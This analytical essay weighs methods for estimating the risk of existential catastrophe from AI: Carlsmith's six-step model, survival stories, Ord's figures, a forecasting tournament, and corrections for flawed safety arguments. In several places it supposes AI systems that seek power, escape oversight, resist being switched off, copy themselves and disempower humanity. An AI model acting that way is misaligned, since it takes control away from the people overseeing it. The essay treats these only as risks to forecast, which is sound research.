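Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the proposed reference classes provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems right for those outcomes, but reference classes can still help with smaller questions. For example, testers can run AI agents in isolated environments thousands of times and count how often they try to escape. An assessor can use that frequency if she can also estimate how likely the later steps toward a catastrophe are.

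### Dividing the event into steps

The best-known attempt to estimate such a probability for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He divided the danger into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070, and gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
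| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look worth using | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion | 65% |
| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
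| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith said his estimate had risen to more than 10%. His figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the steps remain useful for working out where new evidence belongs. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to the fourth step, although there is no sign that it did damage on anything like that scale, and it provides very little evidence about the fifth. Someone who thinks 5% is far too high can also use the steps to identify which estimate they would change.

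Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways.

- Technical plateau: the science is too difficult, so nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would lead to such systems.
- Alignment: the systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
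- Oversight: some of the systems have dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect these and switch the systems off.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. An assessor estimates the chance that each would succeed if the earlier ones had failed, then multiplies the four chances of failure. The table shows some of the combinations that Cappelen and colleagues consider.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
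|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each safeguard is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so his estimate of the overall risk is 6,561 times as high. Even a person with fairly settled opinions can end up with a wide range. Someone who gives each safeguard between a 5% and a 25% chance of success should put the risk somewhere between 32% and 81%. (The paper prints 24% for the lower figure, apparently by mistake.)

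Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist is too confident and that the risk is at least 5%. Even if there is an 80% chance that extremely powerful AI never appears, an optimist must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if it did to keep the total risk below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues see serious obstacles to each way of surviving. A technical plateau would have to last even though companies are spending heavily on AI and may use AI itself to speed up the research. A ban would need the whole world's agreement, although each country could gain by breaking it. Powerful systems might compete with people for resources and resist human control. Oversight depends on human supervisors and off switches, both of which sometimes fail.

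These obstacles look larger because the paper considers the next few thousand years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. But if the risk were 5% in the first century and halved every century after that, the total would never exceed 10%. Cappelen and colleagues do not expect the danger to fade, because they think new abilities will repeatedly outpace the methods for controlling them. They may be right, but that is a prediction about thousands of years of engineering, and it gives little guidance about the risk by 2100.

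The paper is very valuable because it makes optimists justify their view. A story in which AI destroys humanity sounds speculative, but so does one in which nobody breaks a worldwide ban for three thousand years. The paper's four probabilities, however, need as much support as Carlsmith's six. Someone who knows nothing and assigns 50% to every step gets 6.25% from four steps and 1.6% from six. An assessor can catch this mistake by asking what evidence would change each figure. If she can't name any, that figure is a guess, even if the product looks exact.

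### Ord's estimates

People can also estimate the probability directly, using their overall judgement. Ord does this for every major existential risk in *The Precipice*, where he puts the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six. These are some of the estimates behind that total.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
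| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as permanent dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

If these eight dangers were independent, their probabilities would combine to about 18%, with AI accounting for more than half. The one-in-six estimate therefore depends mainly on a single judgement about a technology with a short record.

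Ord warns readers not to treat his figures as precise or completely objective. He intends them to "show the right order of magnitude" and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. His estimate for AI therefore covers a range from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a response by an admirer of the book, describes even this as surprisingly precise. It suggests that people may reasonably remain unsure about the order of magnitude after years of research.

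The same response examines which dangers Ord's one in ten estimate for AI includes. A machine might seize power, or make a disastrous mistake while trying to follow instructions. It might faithfully obey an owner who wants to rule the world. AI without goals of its own might upset the balance between nuclear powers. Ord mostly discusses machines that seize power but mentions some of the other dangers, so a reader who agrees with his estimate may have a different set of dangers in mind.

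A single person's judgement gives no sign of when it has gone wrong. Asking many people at least shows how far they disagree.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events less than two years ahead. The other 89 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and disease.

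Participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, where they wrote down their reasons, argued with one another and revised their figures. The organisers paid for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts about distant events, such as those for 2100, could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded the participants who best predicted what the others would say.

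The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The first three rows below compare AI experts with superforecasters. The last two, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, compare experts of all kinds with superforecasters.

| Forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
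|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI, lower quartile | 0.25% | close to 0% |
| Extinction caused by AI, median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI, upper quartile | 12% | 1% |
| Extinction from any cause, median | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, median | 20% | 9% |

A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with an upper quartile almost fifty times the lower one. The gap between the two groups was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war.

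None of these figures can simply replace Ord's or Carlsmith's, which also cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Several teams gave low figures because killing nearly everyone would be difficult, citing isolated islands, desert populations and uncontacted tribes. That is a good argument that extinction is unlikely, but it hardly affects the probability that people permanently lose control.

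The choice of endpoint cannot explain every difference between estimates, because careful people can also disagree about which of two dangers is greater. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is about thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074% and extinction from engineered diseases at 0.01%, which makes nuclear war about seven times as likely.

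The wording of the question may also affect the estimate. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds. One commenter suggested that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute replied that superforecasters and experts were probably less susceptible, because they were used to probabilities or had already formed a view. This is plausible, but nobody had tested whether the wording affected those two groups.

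The choice of participants could also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. Some participants complained that their teammates made little effort. These are reasons not to treat 3% as the opinion of AI experts in general, though they don't show which group was closer to the truth.

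### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters good judgement, and that the two groups would converge, but neither group's forecasts moved much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

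A more charitable explanation is that the evidence is weak, so reasonable people who start far apart will remain far apart even after sharing all of it. The tournament's results cannot distinguish this from stubbornness, since in either case participants would have kept their original figures.

The institute then brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The concerned group initially put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments well by the end, but they had barely converged.

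The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that might bring the groups together, asking each side how likely an event was and how much it would change their minds. The answer to the best single question could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Both groups considered this development alarming but disagreed mainly about whether it would happen.

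The two groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and included disasters that killed half of humanity and greatly reduced well-being, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics evidently thought that things would take longer to go wrong, not that the problem would be permanently solved. The thousand-year question also covered a wider set of outcomes, so the longer period may not fully explain why the gap narrowed so much. Even so, an assessor who compares figures for different periods could easily mistake a disagreement about timing for one about danger.

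Karger also saw signs that the two groups differed more deeply in how they viewed the world. In the original tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for disease and nuclear war. Some people seem to regard civilisation as fragile, while others expect governments and markets to cope. Part of a forecast about AI may therefore reflect the forecaster's general view of how resilient civilisation is, which has nothing to do with AI.

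### What the early results show

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Almost everyone had underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. The other three AI questions concerned MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

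| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. They are not independent, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models probably produced all of them. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a factor of less than four, which is still a reason to prefer their view of how fast AI would improve.

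It is a much weaker reason to prefer their estimate of extinction. Faster progress brings dangerous systems closer, which should make anyone who expected slow progress more worried about this century. But an estimate of extinction also depends on whether powerful systems will turn against people, whether people could stop them, and whether anyone would survive. No test of mathematics gives direct evidence on those questions. The sceptics in the follow-up study already expected AI to outperform people in most fields by 2100 and still put the risk at 0.1%.

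The results on green technology are another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Experts in each field were more optimistic than superforecasters about their own technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen. The AI experts may have understood AI better, or they may have shared a general enthusiasm for new technology and been right about AI by chance.

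Across all questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. Taking the median can cancel out errors in different directions, but not an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI.

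The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with how worried they were about the distant future, and found almost no correlation. The forecasters' records so far are therefore little help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AI with general human abilities exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

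### Can a good record justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any track record could justify a forecast of extinction. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only by citing past frequencies, a theory, or her own judgement. There are no suitable frequencies for AI extinction and no adequate theory of it. If the forecaster cannot explain her judgement, she can offer only her success with other questions. But someone who has predicted many elections correctly has not earned our trust about an alien landing, and AI extinction is about as far from anything that people have forecast successfully.

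They add that exaggerating rare dangers barely worsens a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring rules. Their example has two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make roughly a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, each would have to make about a trillion. The forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly, so luck on the other questions hides the difference.

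The example is less damaging than it looks, because much of that luck comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on every event with a probability above 1%. By a rough calculation, about a hundred thousand questions would then be enough under the logarithmic rule, and only a thousand or so would concern rare events. An organiser could also ask only about rare events. If G gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and was right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening, whereas if the true probabilities were one in a million, almost certainly none would happen.

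People can therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks, though existing tournaments have asked far too few suitable questions. But a forecaster who accurately estimated the risks of lightning strikes and dam failures might still judge the risk from AI badly. This is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and it counts equally against a forecaster who says one in a million. The tournament's organisers had foreseen some of this difficulty. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback comes slowly and long-term outcomes have few good short-term substitutes.

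Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may prefer the upper part of her range.

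Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The scoring rule rewards her for reporting the average, about 5%, which is half the higher figure but fifty times the lower one. This is not clearly a fault. If she drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns, one with 10% black balls and the other with 0.1%, her chance of drawing a black ball would also be about 5%.

Estimates might also be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor set this possibility aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Whether or not that is a good rule for governments, an assessor who wants to know the size of the risk has to look for errors in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor said that if they had to rely on anyone's figures, they would choose the superforecasters'. They wrote this before the 2025 results, in which superforecasters were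 no more accurate than experts overall and less accurate about AI.

### Why state a number at all?

Supporters of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Anyone who calls a risk negligible, or says that a restriction would make it worse, is making a forecast without saying how confident they are. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a figure. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI disaster at only 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor commented that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

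Words such as "unlikely" are even harder to compare. When 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to such phrases, their answers varied widely. Khan's remark shows that people can also agree on a number and draw opposite conclusions from it, but then they can at least see where they differ.

Forecasts also show how opinion changes. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January. Their estimate rose to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. These forecasters could watch troop movements and soon learned whether they were right, unlike anyone making a forecast for 2100. The example is therefore better evidence for the value of forecasting events that might lead to a catastrophe than for the value of forecasting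 the catastrophe itself.

The two sides hold similar views on this. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting milestones in AI, such as its effects on jobs, if the question measures something important. They point out that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but that the definition depended on exam results, which reveal little about whether AI can do a person's job. They also want forecasters to publish their reasons, and they praise the tournament for doing so. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there is so far less evidence that subjective forecasts help governments than there is for weather forecasts. He compares the tournament to surveys of expected inflation, which give people a common starting point even when the forecasts are wrong.

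Conditional estimates are often the most useful, because a bare claim such as "the risk is 0.1%" gives critics little to examine. A forecaster who adds that the risk would be 1% if an independent body found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being switched off tells critics which evidence to look for, and commits herself to changing her estimate if it appears. For policy, Cappelen and colleagues similarly suggest estimating the probability of destruction given a particular safety strategy. A government choosing between two strategies needs to know how far the risk would differ between them, and it may be able to judge that difference even if nobody can defend a figure for the total risk.

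## Allowing for error in the assessment itself

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that nobody should simply adopt that figure, because the report's argument might contain a mistake. Among a billion arguments that looked this good, many would have hidden flaws. The report's figure is the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, so a decision-maker also needs to account for the chance that the argument is unsound and how likely catastrophe would be in that case.

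A standard rule of probability connects the two:

*P*(X) = *P*(X | A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X | not A) × *P*(not A)

X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound. The first term is the report's figure times the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, times the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at about one in a billion. An assessor thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the probability, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much better explanation than extraordinarily bad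 luck. A report that calls a catastrophe impossible has the same problem, because its argument could also be flawed.

Bostrom draws on this argument in his 2013 paper. He thinks the chance that an analysis is mistaken often matters more than anything in the analysis itself, especially for new technologies and complex social changes. When experts call a risk small, most of the risk may then come from the possibility that they are wrong.

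Retractions give some idea of how often scientific arguments fail. One study that Ord and colleagues cite found that journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about one paper in 16,000. It estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flawed arguments is probably higher.

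But a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and many mistakes change an estimate only slightly. The second term therefore depends just as much on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument failed. For example, suppose someone calculates that a lottery ticket has one chance in 14 million of winning, and there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is wrong. A mistake would give the holder no reason to expect her ticket to win, so her chance stays close to one in 14 million. The correction is large only when a failed argument would leave the catastrophe much more likely than the argument claimed.

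### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues argue that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth starts with a theory of gravity. She uses it to build a model that includes the asteroid's position and speed and leaves out anything she thinks she can ignore, such as the pull of distant planets. Then she does the calculations. The theory and the model only need to be accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity is good enough for many problems, even though Einstein's is more accurate.

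The chance that the whole argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculations are correct. If these chances are 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the argument has about a 2% chance of containing a flaw.

All three kinds of error have occurred in serious work.

- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In hospitals, where a slip can kill, staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful, but consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess.
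- Model: in 1954 the United States tested a nuclear device called Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model ignored reactions involving lithium-7, which produced most of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- Theory: in the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which generates heat inside the Earth. His answer was more than a hundred times too small.

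The distinction is useful because each kind of error needs a different check. A second team repeating Kelvin's calculations would have caught any arithmetical mistakes but still reached the same wrong age for the Earth.

### The collider case

Ord and colleagues apply their method to fears about particle colliders. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York State, might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. A key analysis in the collider's safety report put the probability at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

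The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument made no correction for the anthropic shadow. Ord and colleagues treat this as a proven flaw. However, Tegmark and Bostrom's own estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. If Thomas is right that no correction is needed, the argument had no such flaw. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it first appears, though it shows that experts can disagree about a safety argument long after relying on it.

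The larger example is the Large Hadron Collider, where the main worry was a black hole that might swallow the Earth. Its safety analysis, published in 2008 by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, had three layers. First, several theories imply that such a black hole would quickly evaporate. Second, even if it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced similar black holes that the Earth would have trapped long ago, so the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety. Third, if a black hole were stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

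Ord and colleagues admired this structure but did not think it settled the question. They worked out what someone would have to believe to find the risk acceptable.

1. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive.
2. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. The probability of disaster must then be no more than about 1.5 in ten million (1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion).
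3. Suppose there is only one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument is seriously flawed.
4. The probability of disaster if it is flawed must then be below 0.15% (1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 10<sup>−4</sup>).

They thought it would be too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and stressed that the numbers were only illustrative. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, which is a much weaker claim than that the collider was dangerous.

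A defender of the collider could argue for a figure below 0.15%. A disaster would require that the machine can make black holes and that these survive, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly. A mistake in the safety report would not make any of this true. That seems a good reply, but it is an additional argument of the kind Ord and colleagues wanted to see. The collider's safe operation since then adds little support, because it would almost certainly have run safely even if the risk were one in ten million.

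More extreme figures are harder to defend. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, at a conference, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Suppose there were one chance in a trillion that his argument was wrong, and one chance in a trillion of disaster if it was. The overall risk would then be 10<sup>−24</sup>. That may be too small to matter, but it is ten thousand trillion times as high as 10<sup>−40</sup>.

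### When the correction lowers an estimate

The same formula can reduce a high estimate. Suppose an argument implies a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe, but an assessor thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound and that the risk is 0.1% if it is flawed. Her overall estimate is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or about 5%.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
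|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.99% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The estimate rises in the last row because the argument might have understated the danger. The correction always moves an estimate towards the probability the assessor would accept if the argument failed. It nearly always raises an extremely small estimate, because almost any other figure is higher.

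Serious doubt also lowers a high estimate less than people might expect. An assessor who gives the argument in the third row even odds of being sound can't get below 5%, whatever risk she assigns if it is unsound. To reduce 10% to about 0.2%, she would have to be 99% sure the argument was flawed. A sceptic who shows that an argument for danger is shaky has therefore weakened the case for concern, but still needs positive reasons to think the risk is negligible.

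### Uncertainty inside a chain of steps

An argument can also be sound while its inputs remain uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and an assessor cannot decide whether the probability of each is 0.1 or 0.9. She thinks both values are equally likely, and that knowing the probability of one step would not help her estimate the others. There are then eight equally likely combinations.

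| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |

The risk is below 1% in half the combinations, but the mean is 12.5%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the combination in the last row. The assessor could truthfully tell a minister either that there is an even chance the risk is under 1% or that the probability of catastrophe is one in eight.

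Expected value uses the mean. If there were 800 planets, 100 for each combination, catastrophe would strike on average about 73 of the 100 where all three steps are likely, 24 of the 300 where two are, and three of the other 400. That makes 100 planets out of 800, or 12.5%. An insurer who covered all 800 and priced them as if the risk were below 1% would go bankrupt. An assessor who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on faces the same 12.5% risk of catastrophe.

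The result changes if the uncertainties have a common cause. Perhaps all three steps depend on whether people can find out what AI systems are planning. If so, the probabilities might be either all 0.1 or all 0.9, and the risk would be either 0.1% or 72.9%. The mean would rise to 36.5%, although the assessor would be no less sure about any step. The mean would instead fall below 12.5% if a high probability at one step made a low one more likely at the next, for instance because an obvious danger made people careful.

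Carlsmith estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. That accounts for the effect of one event on the next, but it doesn't remove this problem, because an assessor can still be too optimistic about every step for the same reason.

### Bates's estimate of 1.6%

The best-known attempt to apply this kind of analysis to AI is Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's, that would lead from the invention of human-level AI to an existential catastrophe. The steps covered only systems that escape human control, not those that people deliberately misuse. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

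Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer randomly picked one respondent's answer to the first step, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers together. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more. Low forecasts were common because one low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers to the other steps cannot make up for it, since no answer can exceed 100%.

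Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%. This is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by multiplying together the odds from all 5,000 forecasts and taking the 5,000th root. (A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of one to four.) In the three-step example, this method would give about 3%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 12.5%.

The essay won a third prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, although Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, notes that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries. In the discussion that followed Schukraft's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline should have been the ordinary mean, 9.7%. (The 18.7% is higher because it came from averages of odds, which give more weight to answers close to certainty.)

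Bates borrowed the method from a paper about why we have found no alien civilisations. Suppose God tossed a coin and created ten billion civilisations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The average is five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. The average is misleading because the puzzle is whether there are any civilisations, and the chance of that is only one half. With AI, the uncertain quantity is already a probability. If a coin toss decided whether the risk was 1% or 49%, the chance of catastrophe before the toss would be 25%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 9%, and anyone who accepted bets at those odds should expect to lose money.

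Jaime Sevilla, another participant in the discussion, defended the geometric mean for combining forecasts because it has performed best in practice for complex events. He thought the essay's main mistake was to treat the six steps as independent. Bates had acknowledged that the method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Picking each answer from a different person removes any link between a respondent's answers, so someone who was pessimistic about everything no longer produces a pessimistic forecast. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers together instead raises the ordinary mean from about 9.7% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. The comparison is not exact because some people skipped questions.

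Sevilla's defence and Stein-Perlman's objection are compatible. If the 42 sets of answers are rival opinions about one risk, a geometric mean may be a good way to combine them into a single credence, and Sevilla would apply it to each person's total. But Bates describes the artificial forecasts as worlds we might live in, and the overall probability of catastrophe across possible worlds is the ordinary mean of their probabilities. Neither method can correct the survey's results if the respondents are all too worried or all too relaxed.

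The spread of the forecasts is still informative. Bates recommends finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, since the two call for different precautions. The survey suggests looking at whether an AI system with dangerous resources would go on to disempower humanity. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts gave this an average probability of 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents. The two averages were much closer for most of the other steps.

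A deeper difficulty is the choice of a model in which catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail. Suppose that humanity has several safeguards, as in *AI Survival Stories*, but needs all of them to work. If there are three, and each is equally likely to have a 0.1 or a 0.9 chance of working, the mean chance of survival is 12.5%, so the mean risk is 87.5%. In half the cases the risk is above 99%. An assessor who knew equally little about every safeguard would conclude that we were probably doomed if all of them had to work, and probably safe if one was enough. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, also warns about the limits of "linear" models. He argues that people with no reason to favour one possibility over another should put the risk of destruction higher than it first seems, because of how the safeguards are related.

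### When the chance of error is also a guess

This approach depends on the chance that an argument is flawed and the risk if it is, and Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values for these are almost always out of reach. In their one-in-a-billion example, an assessor might reasonably put each of the two at anything from one in 100 to one in 100,000. The overall risk could then be as high as one in 10,000 or hardly more than the report's own one in a billion. The corrected figure of one in a million is therefore a rough guess, but anyone who keeps the report's figure is also guessing, because they are assuming that a possible flaw in the argument adds almost nothing to the risk.

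*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough figures by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Experts in risk management often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, and when doing nothing is one of the options, waiting for better estimates is itself a choice. This is a good reason to use rough figures, but it doesn't make them more accurate, so an assessor should look for conclusions that still hold when she changes her guesses by a large amount.

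She can sometimes set limits on the overall risk without guessing what the risk would be if the argument were flawed, because that risk must lie between 0% and 100%. If she is sure that the report's argument has at most a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the overall risk cannot be much above 0.1%. For the argument that puts the risk at 10% and has even odds of being sound, the limits are 5% and 55%. Even the lower limit is far from negligible. She should also vary the even odds. If the argument's chance of being sound could be as low as 20%, the lower limit falls to 2%.

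An assessor can work backwards from a decision, as Ord and colleagues did with their 0.15% threshold. People who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below a threshold. The assessor can also change the model to see whether the answer changes. Bates merged some steps that might overlap, reducing six to four, and the geometric mean hardly changed. Using only the experts' answers had more effect, cutting the share of forecasts below 3% from about a half to between 35% and 40%. These checks support the claim that low forecasts are common, but they still assume independence.

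Separate arguments can reduce the chance that an assessment is wrong. If two arguments for safety each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if there is one chance in 10,000 that both rest on the same mistaken theory, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000, and adding more arguments that use that theory cannot bring the chance that all of them fail below that figure. Estimates of AI risk have a similar weakness because many survey respondents have read the same essays, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

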